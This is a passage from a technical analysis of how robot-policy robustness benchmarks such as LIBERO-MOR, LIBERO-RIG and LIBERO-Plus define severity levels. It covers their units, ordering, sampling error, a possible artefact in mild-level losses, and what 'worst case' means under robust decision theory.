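| Brightness (change in light intensity, up or down) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Shadow (share of light intensity kept) | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Splashes (share of image covered) | 5% | 17% | 36% |
| Occlusion (share of image covered) | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Camera shake (maximum rotation) | 0.7° | 2.8° | 8.4° |
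| Shifted camera (maximum rotation and distance) | 5°, 1 cm | 10°, 3 cm | 15°, 5 cm |
| Paraphrase (chance of replacing a word) | 20% | 50% | 85% |
| Vague instruction (chance of removing a detail) | 25% | 60% | 92% |
| Irrelevant clauses | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Typing errors (chance per character) | 3% | 10% | 24% |
| Joint-angle noise (standard deviation) | 0.01 rad | 0.03 rad | 0.05 rad |
| Hand-pose noise (standard deviation) | 10 mm, 5° | 30 mm, 10° | 50 mm, 15° |
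| Missing position report (chance) | 10% | 50% | 100% |
| Command noise (standard deviation, normalised) | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Command delay | 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps |
| Dropped commands (chance) | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Object mass and friction (range of multiplier) | 0.8–1.25 | 0.67–1.5 | 0.5–2 |
| Extra objects | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Chen and colleagues call these severity scales "family-specific" and say that a level refers to the setting applied, not to the policy's success rate, which is measured separately. The values 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 appear in four of the scales: image noise (as a fraction of the pixel range), joint noise (in radians), hand-position noise and camera displacement (both in metres). The four quantities don't all share a unit, so the repetition suggests that the values were chosen partly for convenience.

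Between levels 1 and 2, the severity scale for missing position reports changes both how many reports are missing and what replaces them. At level 1, the software replaces a missing report with the previous one, which is usually close to the true position. From level 2 onwards, it substitutes zeros. If a policy does badly at level 2, the cause may be the larger number of missing reports or the zeros, and it is impossible to tell which from this scale alone.

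Some levels are ranges rather than single settings. For object friction, the software draws a multiplier for the episode from a log-uniform distribution, in which halving is as likely as doubling. The share of level 3 draws that would also have been possible at level 1 is

ln(1.25/0.8) / ln(2/0.5) ≈ 0.32.

Nearly a third of level 3 episodes therefore have a friction setting no more extreme than level 1 allows. Level 3 episodes are still more extreme on average, but the level does not indicate how extreme any one episode is.

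### Physical units

Cui and colleagues define the five levels of LIBERO-RIG by the size of a physical change:

| Fault | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene camera's orientation | 2° | 5° | 10° | 15° | 25° |
| Scene camera's position (arc, change in distance) | 5°, 1.05× | 10°, 1.1× | 20°, 1.2× | 35°, 1.4× | 50°, 1.6× |
| Scene camera's field of view (from 45°) | ±2° | ±5° | ±8° | ±12° | ±18° |
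| Wrist camera's mounting | 1°, 2 mm | 2°, 5 mm | 4°, 10 mm | 8°, 20 mm | 15°, 30 mm |
| Rotated command frame | 2° | 5° | 10° | 15° | 25° |
| Command strength | ±5% | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% | ±50% |
| Control rate (normally 20 Hz) | 25 Hz | 10 Hz | 50 Hz | 5 Hz | 100 Hz |
| Noise on the reported hand pose | 0.5°, 2 mm | 1°, 5 mm | 2°, 10 mm | 4°, 20 mm | 8°, 50 mm |
| Robot base moved | 1 cm, 2° | 2 cm, 5° | 5 cm, 10° | 10 cm, 15° | 15 cm, 25° |
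| Table height | ±1 cm | ±2 cm | ±4 cm | ±7 cm | ±10 cm |
| Gripper pad size | ±5% | ±10% | ±15% | ±20% | ±25% |

Physical units let someone with a real robot look up their own case. If a knock has turned the camera by 10°, for example, they can look at the results for level 3. LIBERO-MOR also uses degrees and millimetres for some corruptions, but a JPEG quality or a normalised command error has meaning only within the software.

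Cui and colleagues defined the levels in physical units, but they chose the magnitudes themselves and do not claim that the mild levels match drift measured in real robots. They started each ladder low to include the point where policies begin to fail. To check that the task was still possible with the command frame rotated, they replayed human demonstrations with the opposite rotation applied to every command. Even at level 5, the replays succeeded about as often as they did without the fault.

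Most faults also have a fixed size at each level, and only their direction is random. The 25° camera rotation, for example, combines turns of 25/√3 ≈ 14.4° about each of three axes, with the direction of each turn drawn separately. The eight possible rotations all have nearly the same total angle, so a level 5 episode cannot by chance be as mild as a level 1 episode.

Errors of the same size in opposite directions may differ in effect. The software limits each component of a command to between −1 and 1. A component of 0.9 becomes 0.45 when commands are 50% too weak. When they are 50% too strong, it would become 1.35, but the limit cuts it to 1, an increase of only 11%. Since policies trained at 20 Hz learn to give large commands, the upward error will often be smaller than the nominal 50%. Gripper pads have a similar asymmetry. Replayed human demonstrations succeeded at 89% to 100% of their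 normal rate with worn pads at every level, but at 37% to 72% with pads 25% too large. A single success rate for "level 5 pads" therefore averages an almost harmless fault with a serious one.

### Difficulty classes

LIBERO-Plus, by Fei and colleagues, has two scales. Its difficulty levels reportedly count how many of four models complete an altered task, so there are five levels, one for each count from zero to four. These levels therefore depend on how the models perform, whereas designers fix the levels in LIBERO-MOR and LIBERO-RIG before any policy runs.

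The other scale is a conventional one, with levels of increasing sensor noise. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) used five of its corruptions, all at severity 5, on the ten tasks of LIBERO-Long. Without adaptation, GR00T-N1.7 succeeded in 78.0% of episodes with fog and 81.5% of clean episodes, so severity 5 on this scale does not mean that models generally fail. The fog appeared only after the episode had begun, which may partly explain this result. A reference to "LIBERO-Plus level 5" is ambiguous unless it specifies the scale.

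Classes based on results measure how difficult a change is for the models tested. A small camera shift counts as hard if every model fails under it, while a dramatic change in lighting that doesn't affect their performance counts as easy. However, the class depends on which models the designers chose, and it can become out of date as models improve. A class of tasks that no model completed may also include some that are impossible.

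Chance also affects which class a task falls into. If each of the four models has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task and tries it once, the probability is 1/16 each for zero and four successes, 4/16 each for one and three, and 6/16 for two, so the same task could land in any class. More attempts per model would reduce this problem.

This method is also biased against the four models. Suppose a benchmark contains many such tasks and puts those that none of the four solved in its hardest class. The original four score zero on those attempts by definition. A fifth model with the same 50% chance would be expected to solve half of the class, so it would look far more robust despite being no better. Re-running the original four with fresh random seeds would remove the fifth model's advantage.

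### Ordinal and interval scales

Severity levels are at best ordinal, meaning that they give an order but not the size of the steps between levels. Race placings are also ordinal, because the gap between first and second may be a second or an hour. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured. LIBERO-RIG's levels for camera orientation don't meet that standard, since the orientation rises by 3° from level 1 to level 2 and by 10° from level 4 to level 5.

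Uneven steps between severity levels limit what one can read from a graph of success against level. Suppose a policy's success rate is 90%, 70% and 50% at LIBERO-MOR's three levels of motion blur. On a graph with evenly spaced levels, these rates form a straight line, falling 20 points per level. But the policy loses 5 points per pixel as the filter grows from 5 to 9 pixels, and about 3.3 points per pixel as it grows from 9 to 15. The same data could support a claim that the decline is steady or that it slows.

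Plotting the physical parameter instead of the level is an improvement, but the choice of unit is not always obvious. LIBERO-MOR's Gaussian noise has evenly spaced standard deviations of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05. Engineers also measure noise by its variance, the square of the standard deviation. The variances are 0.0001, 0.0009 and 0.0025, so the second step is twice the first. For JPEG compression, going from quality 90 to 50 and from 50 to 20 are steps of similar size on the quality scale, but in the usual encoder the first makes the rounding of image detail five times as coarse and the second makes it 2.5 times as coarse.

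Some summaries require only that the levels be ordered by severity. Cui and colleagues report the harshest level that each policy passes before its first failure, where passing means a success rate of at least 80%. They give this level in physical units, such as a camera rotation of 15° for π0.5. The spacing of the levels limits the precision of the result. The next level is 25°, so π0.5 could drop below 80% anywhere between 15° and 25°.

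### The control-rate ladder

LIBERO-RIG's ladder for the control rate does not fit even an ordinal scale well. Its levels alternate between running the robot too fast and too slowly:

| Level | Control rate | Compared with 20 Hz | Change in time per command | Commands in 11 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 Hz | 1.25 times as fast | −10 ms | 275 |
| 2 | 10 Hz | 2 times as slow | +50 ms | 110 |
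| 3 | 50 Hz | 2.5 times as fast | −30 ms | 550 |
| 4 | 5 Hz | 4 times as slow | +150 ms | 55 |
| 5 | 100 Hz | 5 times as fast | −40 ms | 1,100 |

The order depends on how one measures the change. By ratio, the levels are in the right order, since the factor rises from 1.25 to 5. By difference in hertz, 5 Hz should come before 50 Hz, because it is 15 Hz away from 20 Hz, while 50 Hz is 30 Hz away. By change in time per command, the order from mildest to most severe would be 25, 50, 100, 10 and 5 Hz.

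Cui and colleagues warn that these level numbers are not in order of difficulty and that readers should go by the rate. The 5 Hz setting at level 4 cuts the average success rate to 15.3%, the lowest of any fault at that level. At level 5, changing the control rate to 100 Hz is not among the four most damaging faults. The mildest of those four leaves a success rate of 33.1%, so 100 Hz must do less harm than 5 Hz. Ranking the settings by time per command gives the same order, and earlier experiments on the interval between queries help explain why. Before running the tests, the team recorded a prediction that changes in control rate would be mild, which they acknowledge was wrong.

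The benchmark keeps the time limit constant, at 11 seconds for LIBERO-Spatial. In that time OpenVLA-OFT can make about 7 decisions at 5 Hz, 28 at 20 Hz and 138 at 100 Hz. Running too slowly and running too fast are therefore different faults. Two severity scales, one with 10 and 5 Hz and the other with 25, 50 and 100 Hz, would each have a clear physical order.

### The same level number in different suites

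When two suites use the same name and level for a corruption, the settings can be far apart:

| Corruption | Suite | Level 1 | Level 3 | Top level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian image noise (standard deviation) | ImageNet-C | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| | LIBERO-MOR | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| JPEG quality (lower is worse) | ImageNet-C | 25 | 15 | 7 |
| | LIBERO-MOR | 90 | 20 | 20 |
| Defocus blur (approximate standard deviation in pixels) | ImageNet-C | 1.5 | 3 | 5 |
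| | LIBERO-MOR | 0.5 | 4 | 4 |
| Camera rotation | LIBERO-MOR | up to 5° | up to 15° | up to 15° |
| | LIBERO-RIG | 2° | 10° | 25° |
| Noise on the reported hand position | LIBERO-MOR | 10 mm | 50 mm | 50 mm |
| | LIBERO-RIG | 2 mm | 10 mm | 50 mm |

LIBERO-MOR's strongest image noise is weaker than ImageNet-C's mildest. Its strongest compression falls between ImageNet-C's first and second severity levels. Its mildest compression, at quality 90, is probably close to the light JPEG compression that Hendrycks and Dietterich apply to every ImageNet-C image and do not count as a corruption.

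Converting between LIBERO-MOR's severity levels and ImageNet-C's would need a separate rule for each corruption. A single rule, such as treating LIBERO-MOR's level 3 as ImageNet-C's level 1, fails for defocus blur. ImageNet-C specifies this blur by the radius of a disc and LIBERO-MOR by the standard deviation of a Gaussian. The two can be roughly compared because a disc of radius r has a standard deviation of r/2 along each axis. Measured in pixels, LIBERO-MOR's level 3 blur is about as strong as ImageNet-C's level 4.

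The milder noise in LIBERO-MOR may be appropriate, because a robot arm that has to position its gripper accurately may be more sensitive to noise than a classifier is.

The camera rotation settings in LIBERO-MOR and LIBERO-RIG would differ even if their angles were identical. LIBERO-MOR specifies a maximum of 15°, which suggests that many episodes get less, while LIBERO-RIG applies the full angle every time. LIBERO-MOR also moves the camera by up to 5 cm at the same level. LIBERO-RIG rotates the camera without moving it and treats a change of position as a separate fault.

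Hand-pose noise combines position error and orientation error. LIBERO-MOR's mildest setting has a position error of 10 mm, which equals level 3 of LIBERO-RIG, but its orientation error of 5° lies between levels 4 and 5.

### Blur and image resolution

The physical size of a blur measured in pixels depends on the image's resolution. LIBERO's scene camera has a vertical field of view of 45°, so at a distance of 1 m it covers a height of 2 × tan 22.5° ≈ 0.83 m. At that distance, a blur of 15 pixels smears detail across 4.9 cm if the image is 256 pixels high, and across 9.7 cm if it is 128 pixels high. Expressing blur as a fraction of the image's height would remove this difference.

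The ImageNet-C code accounts for resolution by using separate severity scales for small images. For defocus blur at level 5, the highest level, YAMLE lists a radius of 10 pixels for normal-size images, 3 pixels for images 64 pixels wide and 1.5 pixels for images 32 pixels wide. If the normal width is 224 pixels, these radii are a nearly constant share of the width, at 4.5%, 4.7% and 4.7%. The shares at the lowest level vary more, at 1.3%, 0.8% and 0.9%.

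The noise ladders also shrink for smaller pictures, although their values are not in pixels. Gaussian noise at level 5 falls from 0.38 at normal size to 0.18 and then to 0.10, and the last value is below level 2 at normal size. This is probably because an object in a large picture covers more pixels, which lets a model average out more of the noise. Adjusting the ladders did not make results at different sizes interchangeable. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, an earlier version of the ImageNet-C paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018) found that robustness on pictures 32 pixels wide did not predict robustness on larger ones.

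The strength of an image corruption also depends on whether the software applies it before or after resizing the robot's camera image. Suppose the image has 512 pixels on each side and the policy shrinks it to 256 by averaging blocks of four pixels. Averaging four values halves the standard deviation of independent noise, so a standard deviation of 0.05 falls to 0.025 if the noise is added before resizing but stays at 0.05 if it is added afterward. The seven policies that Chen and colleagues tested each prepare images differently, so the same corruption setting at the camera can reach them at different strengths.

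### One camera or both

LIBERO policies typically use a scene camera and a wrist camera. If only one image is corrupt, the policy can still get information from the other. Lee and colleagues apply each corruption to both cameras, so neither image is clean. LIBERO-RIG alters either the scene camera or the wrist camera, and never applies separate faults to both in the same episode. A severity level needs to specify which cameras are corrupt as well as how strongly, because results with one corrupt camera don't measure how a policy performs when both are corrupt.

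The effect of a given setting also depends on the camera. The wrist camera is often much closer to the object. At 10 cm, with the same field of view and a 256-pixel image, a 15-pixel blur covers about 0.5 cm rather than 4.9 cm. The physical error is smaller, but the policy may need that camera for the final millimetres of a grasp.

Severity ladders for robots also have to account for duration, which ladders for still images do not. Noise can change with every image in an episode or keep the same pattern, and the two could have different effects at equal strength. Chen and colleagues include a data file with their ladders that records how long each corruption lasts and which inputs it affects. Lee and colleagues leave the start of each episode clean, so their severity 5 involves less total exposure to corruption than the same setting applied from the first image.

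## Whether a higher level is harder

A severity ladder rests on the assumption that success is monotone, meaning that it falls, or at least does not rise, from each level to the next. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) call this assumption "severity monotonicity" and find many exceptions to it in *VLM-RobustBench*, a test of models that answer questions about images. In robot benchmarks, the assumption holds well for averages over many corruptions, but for one policy under one corruption, success can stay flat, collapse at the first level or rise.

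### Evidence for a decline

The largest body of evidence comes from LIBERO-RIG. Cui and colleagues pooled the results of eight policies under all eleven hardware faults:

| Level | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.2% | 91.3–94.8% |
| 1 | 91.4% | 89.7–92.9% |
| 2 | 84.5% | 82.2–86.5% |
| 3 | 76.7% | 74.2–78.9% |
| 4 | 59.1% | 56.3–61.7% |
| 5 | 50.9% | 48.1–53.6% |

None of the intervals for levels 1 to 5 overlap. The clean and level 1 intervals overlap, but a direct comparison is more precise because both sets of episodes use the same tasks and starting states. In that comparison, level 1 success is 98.1% of clean success, with an interval of 97.8% to 98.4%, so even the mildest faults slightly reduce success.

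These intervals are wide for such a large experiment because the episodes come from just 40 tasks, and attempts at the same task tend to have similar outcomes. Cui and colleagues therefore treat the task as the independent unit. Level 3 alone has 168,000 episodes, and treating each as independent would give an interval of only 76.5% to 76.9%, about one-twelfth as wide.

The average across faults can fall with each level even when some faults do not get harder. In LIBERO-RIG, noise on the reported hand pose has almost no effect on most policies, and the control-rate levels are not in order of difficulty, but the average still falls steadily because the other faults outweigh these two.

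Results for single corruptions are available from LIBERO-Plus. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleMemVLA*, tested a policy that receives a video of the recent past as well as the current images. Its success rate fell at every step for all five types of sensor noise:

| Corruption | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 100% | 95% | 76% |
| Glass blur | 93% | 89% | 79% |
| Gaussian blur | 95% | 78% | 47% |
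| Zoom blur | 96% | 77% | 44% |
| Fog | 93% | 80% | 39% |

The noise tests contain 1,601 altered tasks, an average of about 107 for each corruption at each severity level, and the policy tried each task once. Chance alone could explain the fall from 89% to 79% under glass blur, but it is very unlikely to explain why results declined at each higher severity level under all five corruptions. Three results can come in six orders, so if severity made no difference, the probability of all five declining this way would be about (1/6)⁵, or 1 in 7,800.

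How steeply performance declines may depend on the policy. Fog hurt this policy more than any other corruption at the high setting, but GR00T-N1.7 lost only 3.5 points to strong fog in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. Yin and colleagues point out that the fog pattern changes from one image to the next, which makes the remembered video inconsistent. A policy that uses only the current image would not have this problem. The two experiments also differed in other ways, including when the fog began.

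The same policy's success rate also fell across LIBERO-Plus's five difficulty levels, from 90.5% to 88.1%, 83.4%, 74.3% and 56.3%. This is weaker evidence that larger changes are harder, because the levels are based on how four other models performed, not on the size of the change. The decline mainly shows that models tend to agree on which altered tasks are hard.

### Glass blur in still images

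Saxena and colleagues applied 42 corruptions, each at a low, middle and high setting, to the images in two multiple-choice tests. On MMBench, which depends heavily on the images, mild glass blur lowered nine models' scores by an average of 8.1 points. The high setting of brightness reduction, which leaves a tenth of the original brightness, lowered them by only 1.6 points. The paper's separate table for the Qwen family lists a 4.0-point drop for that setting, which is still smaller than the drop from mild glass blur.

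This comparison shows that "low" for one corruption can be harder than "high" for another. It does not contradict monotonicity, which concerns the levels of a single corruption. The results for glass blur alone do contradict it:

| Model family | Points lost at low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 7.0 | 5.6 | 4.1 |
| InternVL3.5 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |

The cause may be how glass blur works. It usually shuffles neighbouring pixels and smooths the image. Stronger smoothing may remove some of the jagged edges that shuffling creates, so the image would look worse to a person but be easier for a model. Saxena and colleagues did not test this explanation.

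Across all the corruptions and models, success rose at some point as severity increased in 30.2% of the curves on MMBench and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro. Saxena and colleagues argue that these reversals reflect true model behaviour because their corruptions and seeds are fixed. Fixed seeds ensure that a second run gives the same answers, but the result still depends on which questions are in the test. Their sample has 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, and one more correct answer at a higher severity is enough to count as a reversal.

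Harmless corruptions will often produce such reversals. If a corruption has no effect at any level, the three scores differ only by chance, and five of their six possible orders contain a rise. At the low setting on MMBench, 304 of 378 results were no more than a point below the clean score. Scores on MMMU-Pro have less room to fall, because removing the image lowers them by only 11.9 points, compared with 46.7 on MMBench. Much of the reversal rate may therefore come from corruptions that have little effect. The glass blur reversal is more convincing because the losses are large and decline in both families.

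Robots may not show the same reversal. In the LIBERO-Plus results above, glass blur became more harmful at each level. The two benchmarks may use different settings, and a robot has to act on a series of pictures rather than answer one question about a single picture.

### Response curves in LIBERO-MOR

LIBERO-MOR has a separate curve for every policy and corruption. These examples from Chen and colleagues cover the main shapes:

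| Corruption | Policy | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted camera | π0.5 | 97.0% | 68.5% | 46.0% | 31.5% |
| Camera shake | GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 66.0% | 64.0% | 31.5% |
| Irrelevant clauses | OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Motion blur | OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 56.0% | 26.5% | 2.0% |
| Motion blur | TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 65.5% | 66.5% | 64.5% |
| Motion blur | UniVLA | 79.0% | 4.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
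| Extra objects | π0.5 | 97.0% | 75.5% | 82.0% | 93.0% |

π0.5 declines steadily as the camera moves further from its usual position. Command delay also produces a decline, and does so for all seven policies, which keep between 15.7% and 44.5% of their clean success at level 3.

GR00T-N1.7's success rate hardly changes between the first and second levels of camera shake, then falls by more than half at the third. This is partly because the levels are unevenly spaced, with the maximum rotation rising by 2.1° from the first to the second and by 5.6° from the second to the third. But the loss per degree also grows, from about 1 percentage point to about 6, so the policy seems to pass a threshold.

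At level 1, a single irrelevant clause in the instruction makes OpenVLA-OFT fail almost every time. AVA-VLA succeeds only 1.5% of the time at this level, while the other five policies keep roughly 60% to 73% of their clean success. Level 1 is already too severe for the two policies that fail. The results don't show whether a shorter or less distracting clause would have been harmless to them, and adding more clauses provides no further information.

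The three rows for motion blur show that the effect of raising the severity level depends on the policy as well as the corruption. Under the same three filters, one policy's performance declines steeply, another's doesn't change further after level 1, and a third policy fails immediately. A severity scale that spreads OpenVLA-OFT's results over a useful range is therefore uninformative for UniVLA.

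### Reversals and sampling error

Each point on these curves comes from 200 episodes, made up of five attempts at each of 40 tasks. For a true success rate of 60%, the standard error is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.035,

and the 95% interval is 1.96 times that in either direction, or about 7 points. A measured 60% is therefore compatible with a true rate between roughly 53% and 67%.

A reversal is a difference between two such measurements, and both contain error. If the two sets of episodes were independent, the margin for the difference would be √2 times the margin for a single measurement, or 9.6 points. The true margin is probably somewhat smaller, because Chen and colleagues use the same tasks and seeds at every level, so some of the random error cancels out.

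Most reversals fall well inside this range. Of the 110 curves for OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5, UniVLA, GR00T-N1.7 and TBD-VLA, 39 rise at some point. Those 39 curves contain 46 upward steps, of which 37 are 5 points or less. Sampling error could explain, for example, GR00T-N1.7's rise from 61.5% to 67.0% with stronger image compression, or TBD-VLA's rise from 65.0% to 71.5% with deeper shadow.

Only three of the upward steps exceed 7 points, and all three occur when the number of extra objects on the table goes from three to five. UniVLA rises by 9.5 points, TBD-VLA by 9.0 and π0.5 by 11.0. The other four policies also improve at this step, but by less. If the extra objects made no difference, the probability that seven independent policies would all improve is 1 in 128. The policies aren't fully independent because they face the same scenes, but their agreement still suggests a common cause.

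Chance cannot explain the full rise for π0.5. It failed in 49 episodes with one extra object and in 14 with five. Even if the 14 failures were all in different episodes from the 49, so that 49 outcomes improved and 14 got worse, chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in 10,000 times.

Chen and colleagues suggest that small reversals may come from sampling, quirks of certain tasks or accidental benefits during an episode. They recommend comparing recordings of the paired episodes to find out. None of these suggestions readily explains why a table with five extra objects would be almost as easy as an empty one.

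The corruption may sometimes fail to take effect. The software places each object at a random spot where it does not collide with anything. If it runs out of room and leaves objects out, some level 3 episodes could be nearly clean. Nothing in the paper indicates that this happens, but counting the objects in each scene would be an easy way to check. LIBERO-RIG has a similar check for its table-height fault. It stops with an error if the change would not affect the scene, so a clean episode cannot count as corrupted.

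### Flat curves and unused inputs

A flat curve may mean that the policy copes with the corruption, or that it never relied on the corrupted input. The masking tests in *LIBERO-VPro* illustrate the second case. They hide between 25% and 100% of an object at various stages of the task, or hide the places where the robot makes contact:

| What the mask hides | Points lost, OpenVLA-OFT | Points lost, other five policies |
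|---|---|---|
| Target object | 5.7 | 3.8 to 12.3 |
| Receptacle | 42.7 | 0.2 to 7.4 |
| Gripper or contact area | 80.8 | 20.9 to 49.7 |

Hiding the target reduces every policy's performance far less than hiding the gripper or the contact area, even though the target would seem to be the most important thing in the picture. LingBot-VA loses only 0.2 points when the mask hides the receptacle. The size of a change to the image is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the policy.

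A policy may also succeed under a mask because it has memorised the motion. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate collapsed when another object took the target's usual place, which suggests this kind of memorisation. Success might then barely fall as the masks get larger, and a reader could mistake the nearly flat curve for robust vision.

To tell these cases apart, experimenters have to change the information in the input, not just degrade it. For images, they can move the target object. If the policy ignores the new position, the curve is flat because the policy is repeating a learned motion. For the arm's own sensors, they can replace the reported hand pose with random values, as Cui and colleagues did.

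### The drop at LIBERO-MOR's mildest level

In nearly all the LIBERO-MOR curves, the success rate falls sharply between the clean runs and level 1, the mildest setting. Averaged over the 22 corruptions, π0.5's success rate falls from 97.0% on clean runs to 70.6% at level 1, 63.6% at level 2 and 53.8% at level 3. It loses 26 points by level 1 and 17 more over the next two levels.

The loss is also surprisingly uniform. Of π0.5's 22 scores at level 1, 18 lie between 68.5% and 76.0%. The corruptions behind these 18 scores include slight changes in lighting, a few typing errors, small errors in the joint angles and a 5% chance of losing a command. They enter the control loop at different points, so one would expect them to do different amounts of damage.

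The barely visible JPEG compression at quality 90 is the clearest case, and the losses are not confined to π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT:

| Policy | Clean | JPEG quality 90 | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5% | 70.0% | 22.5 |
| UniVLA | 79.0% | 50.5% | 28.5 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5% | 64.5% | 31.0 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0% | 61.5% | 33.5 |
| AVA-VLA | 95.0% | 61.0% | 34.0 |

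Other benchmarks give no reason to expect losses this large. Saxena and colleagues found that stronger compression, at quality 80, lowered the performance of the Qwen and InternVL families by 0.2 points each. All of LIBERO-RIG's faults together lowered performance by 1.8 points at level 1. The policy that Yin and colleagues tested succeeded in at least 93% of episodes under every type of mild noise.

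Chen and colleagues mention an "initial clean-to-perturbed loss" in TBD-VLA's motion blur results but do not explain it. Some runs carry the identifier of an older test list, but they cannot fully explain the loss because they belong only to π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT. A difference that affects all corrupted runs but not the clean ones would fit the published scores better, though this is an inference and the paper does not report such a difference.

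The time limit is one possible explanation. Chen and colleagues report a limit of 220 steps for every episode. The official LIBERO-Plus protocol, which Yin and colleagues followed, allows 520 steps for LIBERO-Long and 220, 280 or 300 for the other suites. Yet π0.5 failed in only 6 of 200 clean episodes, so it must have completed at least 44 of the 50 in LIBERO-Long. It would be surprising if so many finished within 220 steps, less than half the official limit for that suite.

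If the clean runs had a longer limit than the corrupted ones, most LIBERO-Long episodes would fail only in the corrupted runs. These episodes make up a quarter of the benchmark, so success would fall to about three quarters of the clean rate. That would be about 72.8% for π0.5 (0.75 × 97.0) and 69.4% for OpenVLA-OFT, both close to their scores under light compression. The other policies score lower than predicted, but a short limit could also interrupt slower policies in the Object and Goal suites.

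The extra-object results count against this explanation. With five extra objects, π0.5 succeeded in 93.0% of episodes, so it must have succeeded in at least 36 of the 50 LIBERO-Long episodes. It could not have done so under a limit that makes most long tasks impossible, unless those runs used yet another limit.

The limit might also cause failures without any difference between the runs. If long tasks normally finish just in time, a corruption that slows the robot slightly would make them fail. But a small change in brightness should hardly slow the robot, and a table full of obstacles should slow it more.

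Success rates for each suite would help identify the cause. If nearly all the losses from light compression are in LIBERO-Long, the time limit is probably responsible. If the losses are similar in all four suites, the cause is more likely to be how the software handles images, commands or the simulator during corrupted runs. Chen and colleagues list a breakdown by suite among their data files, so this check may not need new experiments.

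### Running the corruption at zero strength

A more direct test is to run the corruption software with the corruption strength set to zero. These episodes use the same code, time limit and data files as the corrupted runs, but the policy should receive exactly the same inputs as in a clean run. Zero strength means a standard deviation of zero for noise, zero steps for delay, and a probability of zero for dropped commands. Motion blur can use a one-pixel filter. JPEG compression has no setting that leaves every image intact, so the compression step would have to return the image without encoding it.

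If π0.5 succeeds in about 97% of zero-strength episodes, the test setup would not be lowering its success rate, and light compression would be causing the 22.5-point loss. If it succeeds in about 75%, the test setup would be causing the loss, and compression at quality 90 would have almost no effect. A result in between would mean that both contribute.

The control would require little computation. With 200 episodes, the standard error of the difference between 97% and 74.5% is about 3.3 points, so a gap of 22.5 points would be easy to detect. Running one control for each combination of the five entry points and seven policies would take 5 × 7 × 200 = 7,000 episodes, compared with the 93,800 in the benchmark. If the policy and simulator are deterministic, a few episodes would be enough, because each zero-strength episode should match its clean counterpart step by step.

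In a related check, Cui and colleagues require their software to reproduce a set of stored reference results exactly before any run. This confirms that the basic setup is correct, but not that every corruption's code is harmless when inactive. Their pose noise results provide some of that evidence, because success at level 3 stays within a fraction of a point of the clean rate, so the code that applies the noise cannot lower success much by itself.

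Without a zero-strength control for LIBERO-MOR, the drop in success from level 1 to level 3 is better evidence of a corruption's effect than the drop from clean to level 1. The drop from level 1 to level 3 may still understate the effect, because if a quarter of the episodes fail for an unrelated reason, the corruption can only lower success in the rest.

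## What a test at the most severe setting shows

A test at the highest severity level measures only one of at least three quantities that "worst case" can mean. Chattopadhyay and colleagues label severity level 5 "worst", so readers may take a result at that level as the policy's worst-case performance.

### Three meanings of "worst case"

Let S(f, k) be a policy's success rate under corruption family f at severity level k, and let K be the highest level in that family's ladder. The three quantities are:

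- Top-rung success = S(f, K). This is the success rate at the most severe setting of one family.
- Tested minimum = min S(f, k) over all f and k. This is the lowest success rate anywhere in the benchmark, at any level of any family.
- Robust value = min S(u) over all u in U. Here U is the set of all environments the robot might face, and S(u) is its success rate in environment u. U might contain every camera angle up to 25°, every delay up to five steps and every combination of the two.

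If U includes everything the benchmark tested, then

robust value ≤ tested minimum ≤ top-rung success.

A benchmark can therefore show that a policy's worst case is at least as bad as the worst result measured, but it can't rule out a worse one.

The robust value comes from robust decision theory, in which a planner assumes the least favourable environment in U and picks the policy that does best there. For decisions made step by step, the usual model is the robust Markov decision process. Iyengar, in *Robust Dynamic Programming* (2005), and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005), set out its theory. An ordinary Markov decision process has one known probability distribution over the next state for each state x and action a. The robust version has a set P(x, a) of possible distributions, and the value of a state is

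V(x) = maxₐ min_{p ∈ P(x, a)} [ r(x, a) + γ Σ p(x′) V(x′) ],

where r is the reward for the step, γ is a discount factor, and the sum runs over the possible next states x′. The planner chooses the best action, and an imaginary opponent then chooses the most harmful distribution.

In this equation, the opponent can make a new choice in every state, so the result can be more pessimistic than under any constant fault. Suppose a task consists of a forward move and then a turn. On a slippery floor, the move works 90% of the time and the turn 70%. On a rough floor, the move works 70% of the time and the turn 90%. The robot succeeds in 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of attempts on either floor. An opponent who can change the floor between the two actions can make it rough for the move and slippery for the turn, which reduces the success rate to 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%.

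The basic theory covers uncertain dynamics but assumes that the policy sees the true state, so it must be extended to cover sensor corruption. Suites such as RRLS (2024) and Robust-Gymnasium (2025) offer simulated tasks with disturbances for developing and testing robust reinforcement learning methods. Any finite list of tests still gives only the lowest performance among the conditions tested, which may be higher than the robust value.

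### Why the top rung is not the worst case

A lower severity level can be harder than the highest one. For example, LIBERO-RIG's control-rate levels are not in order of difficulty. On LIBERO-Object, Cui and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 88.4% of episodes at level 5 (100 Hz) but only 1.2% at level 4 (5 Hz).

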